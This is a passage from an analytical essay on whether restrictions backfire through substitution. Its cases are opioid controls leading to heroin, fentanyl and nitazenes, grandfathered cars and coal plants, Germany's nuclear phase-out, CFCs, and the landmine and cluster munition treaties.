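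Heroin was also cheaper. *Intertwined Epidemics*, a study of overdose hospitalisations from 1993 to 2009, puts the street price of OxyContin in the early 2000s at about $0.50 a milligram and that of pure heroin at $0.56. An injecting user needs only a third to a half as much heroin as OxyContin for the same effect, so heroin cost roughly 40–55% as much per dose.

These facts show that people were already moving from pills to heroin, but they do not explain why heroin deaths suddenly began rising sharply in September 2010, or why they rose most where OxyContin misuse had been highest. *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* lists a gradual fall in heroin prices and rise in purity among the causes, but these do not explain the timing or the location either. Prices fell only slightly between 2010 and 2012. According to Evans and colleagues, each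 1% cut in price would have had to raise demand by more than 15% to account for the rise in deaths.

*Increases in Heroin Overdose Deaths*, which covers 28 states from 2010 to 2012, reports that changes in heroin deaths and painkiller deaths were positively correlated. If people were swapping one drug for the other, heroin deaths should instead have risen more where painkiller deaths fell more. However, a death involving both drugs may be counted in both categories, and both kinds of death will tend to rise in a state whose drug problem is worsening for some other reason.

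Other critics accept that a restriction pushed people to heroin but doubt that the new OxyContin tablet was the main one. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* concludes that in West Virginia a general fall in painkiller shipments may have mattered more than the tablet, partly because the state received so much hydrocodone. Another possible cause is Florida's closure of its "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone, including many visitors from other states. Most of that crackdown came in the second half of 2011, too late to have started the rise in heroin deaths. Evans and colleagues estimate that it explains at most a quarter of the increase in the states whose residents used those clinics. If these critics are right, the main studies overstate the damage done by Purdue's tablet, but not the damage done by restrictions on prescription opioids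 as a group.

### Hydrocodone and the iron law of prohibition

In October 2014 the DEA moved hydrocodone combination pills, then the most widely prescribed opioid painkillers in the country, into a stricter legal category. After that, patients needed a new prescription for every refill. Hydrocodone prescriptions fell 26% between June 2013 and June 2015.

Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids*, checked whether buyers turned to cryptomarkets, which are online marketplaces where people trade illegal goods anonymously using cryptocurrency. They used software to copy the listings on 31 of these sites about every two weeks until July 2016, and estimated sales from the number of customer reviews. By the end, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by US vendors, compared with the 6.7% projected from the trend before the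 restriction. Prescription opioid sales by vendors outside the United States showed no such jump, and neither did US sales of sedatives, steroids or stimulants. Sales rose before the number of listings did, which suggests that sellers were responding to demand from buyers.

The mix of opioids changed too. Fentanyl went from the least purchased of the four main prescription opioids on these sites just before the rule to the second most purchased by July 2016. Martin and colleagues connect this to the "iron law of prohibition", the idea that cracking down on a drug's supply leads illegal sellers to switch to stronger drugs. A smuggler's risk depends more on the size of the package than on the number of doses in it, so stronger drugs bring more profit for the same risk. One kilogram of fentanyl can replace about 50 kilograms of heroin.

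This is good evidence that some buyers went online, but weak evidence that the rule increased harm. The doubling is relative to a projection from only about a year of earlier data, and that projection could be anywhere from 3.7% to 9.6%. The study measured shares of sales, and growth in heroin and other illegal opioids slowed at about the same time, which would raise the shares of other drugs. Nobody knows how many patients who lost hydrocodone became buyers. Cryptomarket customers are mostly young, educated men, who are probably not typical of people with repeat prescriptions for pain. Fentanyl was also spreading through street dealing in those years, so its rise online may have had little to do with hydrocodone.

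Some hydrocodone patients moved to weaker products containing codeine, which the iron law does not predict. This makes sense if the law describes smugglers and not patients. A patient who stays with a doctor or a pharmacy usually gets a milder drug. The danger is to patients who leave the legal market, and the cryptomarket study can't show what share did.

### From fentanyl analogues to nitazenes to orphines

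Heroin was a legacy substitute that was more than a century old and already had a network of dealers. Anyone planning the OxyContin reformulation could have looked up roughly how deadly it was. Controls on illegal laboratories have more often led to new substitutes, much as a limit on chip performance can lead a manufacturer to design a chip just below the limit.

The simplest way to get around a drug ban is to alter the banned molecule slightly. This produces an analogue, a close chemical relative that may have similar effects but is not covered by a list of named drugs. China, the main source of both fentanyl and the chemicals used to make it, had controlled fentanyl and eleven analogues since 1996, according to *The Evolving Regulatory Landscape for Fentanyl*. Because laboratories could keep making analogues that were not yet listed, China banned fentanyl-related substances as a class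 in May 2019, including ones that nobody had made.

The ban seems to have reduced direct shipments of fentanyl from China. Border seizures of these shipments fell from over 116 kilograms in 2017 to under 200 grams in 2019, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. Part of that fall must have come before the ban, which covered only the last eight months of 2019. The ban did not reduce American deaths, because Mexican traffickers bought the ingredients from China and made the fentanyl themselves. The main response to the first class-wide ban was therefore to evade it by making the same drug in a different country.

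A smaller part of the market did move to new chemistry. *Activation of μ‐opioid receptors by MT‐45*, a 2020 pharmacology paper, suggested that the Chinese controls could lead to more synthetic opioids outside the fentanyl family. That happened with nitazenes, a group of opioids that Swiss chemists developed as painkillers in the 1950s but no company ever sold as medicines. Some are stronger than fentanyl. They count as a new substitute despite their age, because almost nobody used them before 2019. They have since caused deaths in North America and Europe, with an especially heavy toll in Estonia and Latvia. In July 2025 China banned nitazenes as a class too. Attention has now turned to orphines, another chemically distinct family of strong opioids, which a ban on nitazenes does not cover.

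The evidence that each ban produced the next drug is moderate for the first step, from China's fentanyl ban to the nitazenes. Producers had an obvious motive to switch, pharmacologists predicted it, and the timing roughly fits. Isotonitazene, the first nitazene to spread, was on sale in Europe by April 2019, the month China announced the ban. That is almost too early for the ban to be the cause, since it had not yet taken effect and production must have started before the announcement. The seller may have been reacting to the United States' temporary class-wide ban on fentanyl-related substances in 2018, or just trying out a new product. The Taliban's 2022 ban on growing opium poppies may also help explain the later spread of nitazenes in Europe, where most heroin comes from Afghanistan.

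The second link, from the nitazene ban to orphines, is weaker. Brorphine, an orphine, had reached American drug users by 2020, five years before China banned nitazenes, so the ban cannot have started the use of orphines, although it may have given sellers a reason to return to them. No study of either ban compares more exposed places with less exposed ones, as the OxyContin research did. No one has estimated a displacement rate, and the total effect on harm is unknown.

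New substitutes can still be dangerous in ways that heroin was not. Nobody has tested their effects on people, fentanyl test strips do not detect nitazenes, and hospital laboratories may not look for a drug that is new to them. Sellers can also mail tiny quantities to places with no established heroin trade, so the local scarcity that seems to have protected some American states in 2010 would help less. But sellers of a new drug have to find customers. In the United States, nitazenes have caused far fewer deaths than fentanyl, which was already cheap and available.

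### Did a supply shock bring deaths down?

The recent fall in US opioid deaths may be evidence that a shortage of fentanyl reduced harm, which would mean that restricting opioids doesn't always push people to something worse. Deaths fell from 79,002 in 2023 to 53,772 in 2024, according to *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*.

In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov and colleagues (2026) argue that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade helped to cause this. They suggest the disruption may have resulted from the Chinese government's tighter control of precursors, the chemicals from which traffickers make fentanyl. Their evidence is indirect. The purity of fentanyl powder seized by the DEA fell from about 25% in mid-2023 to 11% at the end of 2024, and users complained of shortages. In an earlier analysis,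 *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, Vangelov and Reuter found the word "drought" in about 0.1% of threads on Reddit's fentanyl forum between January 2020 and June 2023 (18 of 13,682), and in about 3.6% over the following 16 months (143 of 3,993).

Deaths fell in Canada at around the same time. Mexican traffickers make most of the fentanyl that kills Americans, and Canadian laboratories make most of what kills Canadians, but both buy precursors from China. Jonathan Caulkins, one of the paper's authors, told the Washington Examiner that they suspect something happened in China, "whether it was official action or otherwise", because it supplies both.

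The timing weakens the Chinese part of the argument, because the United States and China announced their cooperation in November 2023, months after deaths had begun to fall. Chinese officials may have started quietly before then, but *Fentanyl Deaths Fall As Evidence Points To China Crackdown Trump Long Advocated* (2026) quotes Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution, who thought this unlikely because relations between the two countries were so poor at the time.

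In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) dispute the purity evidence. They argue that if purity drives deaths, deaths should also have risen while purity was rising. They split the period in two and compared the DEA's national purity figure with the monthly fentanyl death rate in each region.

| Region | Change in death rate while purity doubled (July 2022 to September 2023) | Change in death rate while purity halved (October 2023 to September 2024) |
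|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Deaths rose with purity only in the West. Dasgupta and colleagues then compared deaths with consumer price inflation and consumer confidence, neither of which directly affects whether a dose is fatal. Both correlated more closely with deaths than purity did. Many things rose and fell together around the pandemic, so a correlation between two of them is weak evidence that one caused the other. The purity figures may also be misleading, because in 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated on wholesale seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what people buy on the street.

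This is a strong objection to using the purity series as proof, but much of the case for a shortage remains. If the DEA's sampling inflated purity in 2023, the measured rise in the first period may not have happened on the street, and there would be no reason to expect deaths to follow it. The paper's statistical models also had only 12 to 15 months of data for each period, so they could easily miss a real effect. The last column of the table arguably supports a shortage. Deaths fell by nearly the same proportion in all four regions within a year, even though the regions had been moving differently before. A common shock explains this more easily than local treatment programmes improving everywhere at once. Still, the first column shows that deaths in the Midwest had already fallen by almost half before the measured drop in purity. A shortage probably sped up a decline that had started for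 other reasons.

Those reasons could include wider use of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and the deaths of many of the people most at risk. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* also points to a fall in prescribing. US sales of prescription opioids fell by more than a third from 2011 to 2019, so fewer people became dependent. The estimated number of Americans with an opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019. If that is part of the explanation, limits on prescribing both pushed some existing users towards heroin and then fentanyl, which killed many of them within a few years, and kept other people from becoming dependent later. Evans and colleagues had allowed for a similar delayed benefit from the new OxyContin tablet, but roughly estimated it at only 120 fewer deaths a year. The benefit from a general fall in prescribing could be much larger, though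 no one has compared it with the deaths from switching.

If precursor controls did cause the fentanyl shortage, they left different substitutes available than the OxyContin change did. In 2010 heroin was cheaper than the pills and unrestricted in practice. In 2023 no equally cheap opioid was available to replace fentanyl on the same scale, so sellers diluted what they had, often with sedatives and numbing agents. The iron law predicts a move to something stronger, such as nitazenes, which may still happen. No such move had reversed the fall in deaths by 2025, when provisional and incomplete figures showed 39,931 opioid deaths.

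## Emission rules that spare old cars and power plants

People often already own the older substitute for a new car or power plant, whereas vapers and drug users had to find one. Governments usually exempt existing machines from new emission standards, a practice called grandfathering. *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) gives the usual reasons: it is cheaper to build pollution controls into a new plant than to add them to an old one, it seems unfair to change the rules midway, and existing owners have more political influence than future ones. The older machine therefore stays legal by design, and it is usually dirtier than the new one that the rule makes more expensive.

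### How a standard for new cars keeps old ones on the road

The economist Howard Gruenspecht described the mechanism in a 1982 paper on American car emission standards, and economists now call it the Gruenspecht effect. The standards raise the price of new cars because manufacturers have to add equipment. Some people who would have bought a new car then keep their present one or buy a used one. Used cars are in limited supply, so their prices rise, and it becomes worth repairing cars that would otherwise have been scrapped.

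An owner scraps a car when a repair would cost more than the car's value in working order minus its scrap value. Suppose a 15-year-old car would sell for $2,700 in working order and a scrapyard would pay $300 for it. The owner will spend up to $2,400 on repairs, so if the gearbox fails and a new one costs $2,500, the owner scraps it. If a new standard has raised used-car prices by $200, the limit becomes $2,600 and the owner buys the gearbox.

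Fuel economy standards also affect which used cars stay on the road, because a manufacturer can raise its average by selling fewer new cars with large engines. People who want a large engine then look for a used car. The used cars that burn the most fuel therefore gain the most value, and their owners keep them running longest.

Gruenspecht applied this reasoning to the 1981 US limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. According to Stavins, Gruenspecht estimated that the limits reduced new car sales by 2–5% over five years. He also estimated that, over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than without the new limits, and hydrocarbons up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxides fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide would be 4.5% lower and hydrocarbons 15% lower. The figures for later years must be forecasts, since the paper came out in 1982.

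By these estimates, the rule increased emissions of two pollutants at first, then reduced both within about six years. Old cars eventually wear out however much their owners spend on them, so the exemption ends by itself. The OxyContin reformulation, by contrast, had little net effect on deaths at first and caused a large increase later.

A rule meant to cut emissions can increase them if it leads people to keep old cars longer. In 1990 California required manufacturers to include zero-emission cars in their 1998 sales, though it later dropped the requirement. Gruenspecht estimated in 2001 that manufacturers would have spread the cost over all their cars and that new car sales would have fallen by 2–3%. The average new car would have been only slightly cleaner, so the extra pollution from old cars would have more than cancelled the gain.

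### How much fuel is lost

The best evidence on how scrappage responds to prices comes from *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2015). They used US registrations from 1999 to 2009 for cars up to 19 years old, and counted a car as scrapped when it dropped off the register. About 5% of the cars counted as scrapped had gone abroad.

They used changes in the price of petrol to isolate the effect of used-car prices on scrappage, because other factors, such as mechanics' wages, can affect both. When petrol rose by $1 a gallon, the most fuel-efficient quarter of used cars gained about $1,400 in value relative to the least efficient quarter. Expensive petrol doesn't change the cost of a gearbox, so if owners then scrapped fewer efficient cars, it was probably because those cars had become worth more.

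A 1% rise in a car's value reduced its chance of being scrapped that year by about 0.7%. Owners normally scrap about 103 of every 1,000 fifteen-year-old cars in a year. If those cars became 10% more valuable, owners would scrap about 96.

Jacobsen and van Benthem then put this response into a model of the American car market. They simulated raising the fuel economy standard for 2020 from an earlier goal of 35 miles per gallon to 41.7, and then to 54.5 in 2025. The table gives the petrol saved by 2025, in millions of gallons.

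| Assumption | Saving if scrappage did not change | Saving after owners keep cars longer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 7,097 | 6,212 | 12.5% |
| Stronger response of scrappage to price | 7,252 | 6,010 | 17.1% |
| Petrol at $3.00 a gallon, not $1.83 | 6,403 | 5,031 | 21.4% |
| Buyers half as ready to swap new for old | 6,772 | 6,323 | 6.6% |

Smaller increases, of one mile per gallon, gave leakage of 14–16%, so the paper's overall range is 13–16%. The third row may deserve more weight than the first, because $3 was closer to the actual price by the time the paper came out.

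For every 1,000 gallons the standard is expected to save, changes in the used fleet offset about 125, leaving a net saving of 875. The standard would backfire only if those changes offset more than 1,000 gallons, or eight times as much. But a standard that seems to cost $1 per gallon saved really costs about $1.14. People also drive more when each mile is cheaper, and US regulators assume this offsets another 10% of the saving. After both losses, more than three quarters of the expected saving remains.

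This calculation counts only petrol. An old car may burn slightly more fuel than a new one but emit several times as much smog-forming pollution, and it protects its passengers less well in a crash. Leakage could therefore be higher if measured in illness or injuries. The calculation is also a forecast that nobody can check directly, because the US government loosened the later targets in 2020.

### Power plants that did not have to comply

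Exemptions for old machines matter more when the machines last longer. A coal-fired power station can run for half a century, while older AI chips exempt from a rule go out of date much sooner.

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 led to limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal plants. Amendments in 1977 in effect required new plants to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust gas. Under a programme called New Source Review, existing plants were exempt unless their owners made a "major modification". The exemption saved owners a lot of money. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25–150 million to install and $0.8–2 million a year to run, according to an official estimate cited in *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022).

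Congress expected old plants to retire after about 30 years, but more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. This doesn't prove the exemption kept them open. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air*, by the early 1980s it had become technically possible to refurbish an old plant and preserve its efficiency, so some would have lasted longer anyway.

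Most studies that Stavins reviewed found that the rules delayed retirement. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, for instance, estimated that environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. But Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found that plants in areas with strict rules for new plants were more likely to retire than plants elsewhere, the opposite of what the theory predicts. These plants were much less likely to retire, however, if the surrounding areas were strict too. Bushnell and Wolfram's explanation is that an owner can replace a plant cheaply if a nearby area is lenient, and has a reason to keep it if none is. They called the evidence suggestive.

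The published version of the boiler study, by Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), gives stronger evidence because it also accounts for each state's own sulphur rules. The exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, 72% of boilers would still be in use after 20 years with the exemption, compared with 44% without it. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. Scrubbers cost money to run, so a company that has plants with and without them has a reason to use the unscrubbed ones first.

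Owners also had a reason not to improve old plants, because a large enough improvement would end the exemption. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to fit more efficient turbine blades at one of its plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that this was a major modification, and the company had to agree not to raise the plant's output.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, tested whether such cases had a large combined effect by studying a crackdown in the late 1990s, when the EPA took a stricter view of what counted as maintenance and the government sued several utilities. They compared vulnerable plants with plants that already had scrubbers and so had little to lose. Investment fell at the vulnerable plants, but the study found no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions. The industry had called the programme the "greatest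 current barrier" to efficiency at existing plants. These results give that claim little support, though neglected equipment may take years to deteriorate.

### Whether the exemptions raised pollution

Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. In their 2022 draft, they estimated up to $65 billion, even though they found smaller effects on retirement and operating hours. The two figures may not cover the same years, but the gap suggests the damage estimate is much less certain than the evidence on what owners did.

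Both figures compare what happened with what would have happened if old plants had also had to comply, so they measure the effect of the exemption. They don't show that the rule backfired, because that would require a comparison with what would have happened without the rule.

Suppose old boilers retire at 1.6% a year under the rule, compared with 4% without it, and a new plant of the same size replaces each one. Suppose also that a new plant under the rule emits a tenth as much sulphur dioxide as an old one. The table shows total emissions after 20 years, with the starting level set at 100.

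| Emissions of a new plant with no rule, relative to an old plant | Total without the rule | Total with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 75 |
| 80% | 89 | 75 |
| 56% | 75 | 75 |
| 40% | 67 | 75 |

So the rule backfires only if new plants would have been much cleaner without it, which is doubtful for sulphur from coal. Emissions depend mainly on the coal and on whether the plant has a scrubber, so a new plant without one would have emitted nearly as much as an old plant burning the same coal. The 4% rate also overstates the risk of backfire because it is the estimate for old boilers that lose their exemption. With no rule, nobody would have had to buy a scrubber, and fewer boilers would have closed.

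Studies disagree about whether keeping old plants open longer increased pollution. Maloney and Brady concluded in 1988 that delayed retirement had harmed air quality. Nelson and his co-authors also found that plants stayed open longer, but they mostly found no significant effect of a plant's age on its emissions. Stavins suggests that older plants may not have been dirtier because the fuel efficiency of new coal plants stopped improving in the 1970s. The exemption for old plants clearly kept them open and made the rule less effective, but nobody has shown that the country would have had cleaner air with no rule.

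### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany banned nuclear power outright but kept coal plants legal, although coal is an older technology and its air pollution kills far more people. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 nuclear reactors within months. It closed the rest in stages, with the last three closing in 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what replaced the lost electricity. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to predict how much each power plant would produce, given demand, fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power. They ran it with and without the closures. On average the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this (54%), net imports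 10.2 TWh (19%) and gas 8.3 TWh (16%). Other sources replaced nearly all the lost nuclear electricity because households and businesses hardly cut their use when the wholesale price rises slightly.

By the paper's preferred estimate, the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. The estimated total cost was $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from these deaths. The closures increased total deaths unless they prevented accidents that would have killed an average of 11,000 people per decade.

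The claim is that German coal use would have fallen if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, which may seem to show that coal didn't replace nuclear power, but renewable capacity more than doubled over the same period. Comparing actual coal use with this expected fall is right if renewables would have grown just as fast with the reactors open.

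Renewables might have grown less without the closures. After deciding on the closures, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity, so Jarvis and colleagues tested a version in which renewables would have produced 30 TWh less by 2017 without them. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the nuclear power, and that the effect lasted until 2019. The test assumes that the change in the official target captures the whole political effect of the closures. But Germany had first agreed to abandon nuclear power around 2000, under a government that included the Green Party, and had extended the reactors' lives only shortly before Fukushima. If the exit from nuclear power helped win support for renewables over those 20 years, the test misses part of the benefit.

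The number of deaths is also uncertain. Jarvis and colleagues made a second estimate using pollution monitors near the plants, which put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion. At their value of $7.9 million per life, that is about 540 deaths a year. This is probably too low, because it counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. Neither estimate includes pollution from the foreign plants that supplied the extra imports. In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate of the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

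The benefit of the ban was a lower risk of nuclear accidents and less nuclear waste. One estimate puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at $330–750 billion. If a euro is worth about a dollar, the closures would have to prevent one such accident every 41 to 250 years to be worth their cost. The world has had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 1,000 years. The ban therefore probably backfired, unless the German reactors were several times more dangerous than average or people would pay much more to avoid one disaster than to avoid the same harm spread over many years. Avoiding waste storage costs adds somewhat to the ban's benefit, but much of the waste already existed in 2011.

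### CFCs and the gases that replaced them

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) led to better substitutes. Chemists developed CFCs around 1930 to replace the poisonous gases often used in refrigerators, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, but they turned out to destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light from the sun. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

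Few people went back to putting poisonous gases in kitchen refrigerators. Many aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons or pump sprays. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners mostly switched to gases related to CFCs. HCFC-22, which was already in use, does about a twentieth as much damage to ozone per kilogram as CFC-12, the main refrigerant it replaced. HFC-134a, a new substitute, does almost none.

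HFC-134a warms the climate, but CFC-12 warms it about eight times as much per kilogram, so replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a reduced harm to both the ozone layer and the climate. Critics sometimes describe warming from HFCs as a tradeoff for saving the ozone layer, but the problem grew because people used more air conditioning, which would have happened with either gas. Without controls, HFCs could have added 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to cut HFC use by more than 80% over about three decades.

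Smugglers evaded the ban by selling CFCs in the United States in the 1990s. From about 2013, scientists measured new emissions of CFC-11, largely from eastern China, where manufacturers were illegally using it to make insulating foam. Those emissions fell again after the scientists published their findings.

The treaty let people keep old refrigerators and car air conditioners, but it restricted production of the gas they used, which made refills more expensive. The United States added a tax on CFCs from 1990. Owners deciding whether to repair an old machine therefore faced some of the cost of its pollution, unlike owners of exempt cars.

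### Remedies that reach old machines

A fuel tax works in a similar way, because it makes an inefficient old car more expensive to run as soon as it takes effect. Jacobsen and van Benthem found that a $1 rise in the price of petrol changed the number of efficient cars scrapped, relative to inefficient ones, by 16%. Stavins cites estimates that American fuel economy standards cost society 41 to 63 cents per gallon saved, compared with 8 cents for a small petrol tax. He warns against reading too much into the comparison, since the standards were much stricter than the tax and each further gallon is harder to save. But a petrol tax is a poor way to reduce smog. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* notes that it targets greenhouse gases but is only weakly related to local air pollution. Two cars that burn the same amount of fuel can emit very different amounts of smog-forming gas.

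Scrappage payments make owners less willing to repair old cars. In the gearbox example, the new standard raised the most the owner would pay for a repair to $2,600. A $250 payment for scrapping the car lowers that limit to $2,350, so the owner no longer makes the $2,500 repair. Gruenspecht found that adding a payment of this size for 15-year-old cars would result in lower emissions than the standard alone.

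Eligibility matters, however, because "cash for clunkers" schemes, such as the American one of 2009, pay people only if they buy a new car. The last owners of very old cars often do their own repairs and would not be buying new ones. Mian and Sufi found in 2012 that the American scheme changed when people bought cars but did not increase the number they bought.

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and made companies hold a tradable permit for each ton. The largest coal plants came under the cap in the late 1990s and most others from 2000. Old plants were no longer exempt from paying for their sulphur, although they still didn't have to install scrubbers. Bialek and colleagues found that the bias towards old boilers was weaker in states with strict sulphur limits of their own.

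## Controls on landmines, cluster munitions and armed drones

Emission rules exempt machines that already exist, whereas arms treaties don't bind armed groups or governments that don't join. A weapons ban could lead to worse substitutes in two ways. Armies that obey it might replace the banned weapon with something more destructive, and those it doesn't bind might make or sell a cruder or less supervised version.

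### What armies used instead of landmines

An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or comes close, and it can stay dangerous for decades after a war. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, in force since March 1999, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines. Each member has four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its minefields. The treaty now binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Myanmar and both Koreas have never joined.

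The treaty bans a charge that its victim sets off, but allows the same charge if a soldier watches the ground and fires it by remote control. It also allows mines that only a vehicle can set off. Finland, which joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, introduced a charge that jumps into the air and explodes when an operator triggers it. The United States developed a similar system called Spider, in which a tripwire alerts a soldier who then decides whether to fire. Early versions had a switch that let the tripwire fire the weapon by itself, which would have made it the kind of mine the treaty bans, but the US Army dropped that feature.

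Other armies relied on artillery. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) quotes the commander of Latvia's armed forces, who said in January 2024 that modern weapons could achieve "the same or even more powerful effect". He added that mines do little against armoured units and that minefields need guarding around the clock, even in peacetime. Finland's forces said in 2022 that they had adapted to the ban and did not consider mines a critical capability.

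These substitutes are new for some armies and old for others, since artillery is much older than the treaty. Charges that a soldier fires are clearly safer for civilians than mines because they stop being traps when the soldier leaves, although someone still has to collect them. Artillery is harder to judge because some shells fail to explode and then lie in fields much as mines do. In 2024, unexploded and abandoned ordnance other than cluster bomblets killed or injured 1,431 people, almost as many as factory-made antipersonnel mines did (1,540). Of the casualties from such ordnance whose age was known, three quarters were children. But most of this ordnance came from forces that were firing shells for reasons other than a mine ban, and nobody has estimated how many extra shells the treaty's members have fired. Substitution by these armies is well documented, but there is no evidence that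 it raised total harm.

### Casualties since 1999

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes a yearly count of people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance. The count fell from about 9,200 in 1999 to a low of about 3,500 in 2013, then rose to a peak of about 9,400 in 2016. Improvised mines, which armed groups make from fertiliser, old shells or other explosives, became the largest identified cause in the later 2010s. They caused about 3,800 of the roughly 6,900 casualties in 2018.

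| Year | All casualties | Improvised mines | Factory-made antipersonnel mines | Other or unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,093 | 2,126 | 439 | 4,528 |
| 2021 | 5,544 | 1,741 | 414 | 3,389 |
| 2022 | 4,709 | 1,517 | 628 | 2,564 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 2,071 | 833 | 2,853 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 2,077 | 1,540 | 2,662 |

The last column includes antivehicle mines, unexploded ordnance and unidentified mines. Its count fell a good deal after 2020, so part of the rise in the factory-made column may come from better identification. The campaign also says that many casualties go unrecorded, especially in countries at war.

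The total rose again to 6,929 in 2025. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report, says at least 1,955 of these people were killed and 4,930 injured. Syria's casualties rose from 1,015 to 1,602, about 90% of the worldwide increase. Many Syrians were returning home after the fall of the Assad government and walking into areas that fighters had mined years earlier. A yearly count therefore includes casualties from old mines as well as new ones, and it responds slowly when armies change what they do.

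### Did the treaty cause improvised mines?

The mine ban treaty could plausibly have pushed armed groups toward home-made mines. These groups used to buy or steal factory-made mines from government stocks, or receive them from friendly states. Members of the treaty have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), and legal trade has almost stopped. A group that can no longer get a factory-made mine may build one. Home-made mines would be a worse substitute because they are often larger, and their makers use so many designs that deminers find them harder to detect and disarm.

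But the timing fits poorly. Most members had joined by the mid-2000s, and total casualties kept falling until 2013. Casualties from improvised mines then rose during particular wars, including those in Afghanistan, Syria and Yemen. Between 2020 and 2024, casualties from improvised mines hardly changed, while those from factory-made mines more than tripled. Much of that increase seems to have come from Myanmar, where the army makes its own mines and the government has never joined the treaty. BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor* reports that antipersonnel mines caused two thirds of the country's 2,029 casualties in 2024, or about 1,350, though some of those mines may have been improvised.

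Geography doesn't support the theory either. If the treaty pushed armed groups to build mines, they should do so mainly in countries that have joined. The monitor lists six places where armed groups have made improvised mines in recent years. Three are covered by the treaty (Colombia, Gaza and Yemen) and three are not (Egypt, India and Myanmar). Six places are too few to prove much, and weapons cross borders, but the even split suggests that groups build mines whether or not their government has given them up. Armed groups also made mines before the 1997 treaty, including the Viet Cong in the 1960s and Colombian guerrillas in the early 1990s.

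To have backfired, the treaty would also need to have had a very large effect on the use of improvised mines. Suppose it caused every improvised-mine casualty in 2024, which nobody believes. If just one in a thousand of the 55 million destroyed mines would otherwise have injured someone, destroying them prevented 55,000 casualties, or about 26 years of improvised-mine casualties at the 2024 rate. One in a thousand is a guess, and many of those mines would have stayed in depots until they rusted.

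So the claim that the Mine Ban Treaty caused the use of improvised mines is asserted without evidence. The treaty may have led a few groups to build their own mines after a state sponsor stopped supplying them. Mostly, though, it did not restrain people who were never going to obey it. Mali, Burkina Faso and Nigeria, for instance, are parties to the treaty, but improvised mines still cause most of the mine and ordnance casualties there.

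### The case for keeping cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called bomblets or submunitions, over a wide area. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in Dublin in May 2008, bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring them. It exempts a few weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must be able to find a single target and shut itself down. The convention had 111 full members in 2025, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine are not among them.

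The US Department of Defense explained its refusal to give up cluster munitions in a July 2008 policy. Cluster munitions are useful against spread-out targets, such as a column of trucks or a battery of guns. Without them, commanders would have to use more shells or larger single (unitary) warheads. The policy gave the example of an enemy who puts a weapon on the roof of an occupied building, where a large warhead might bring down the building and a few bomblets might not. By this reasoning, giving up cluster munitions could kill more civilians. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons make a similar argument about precision.

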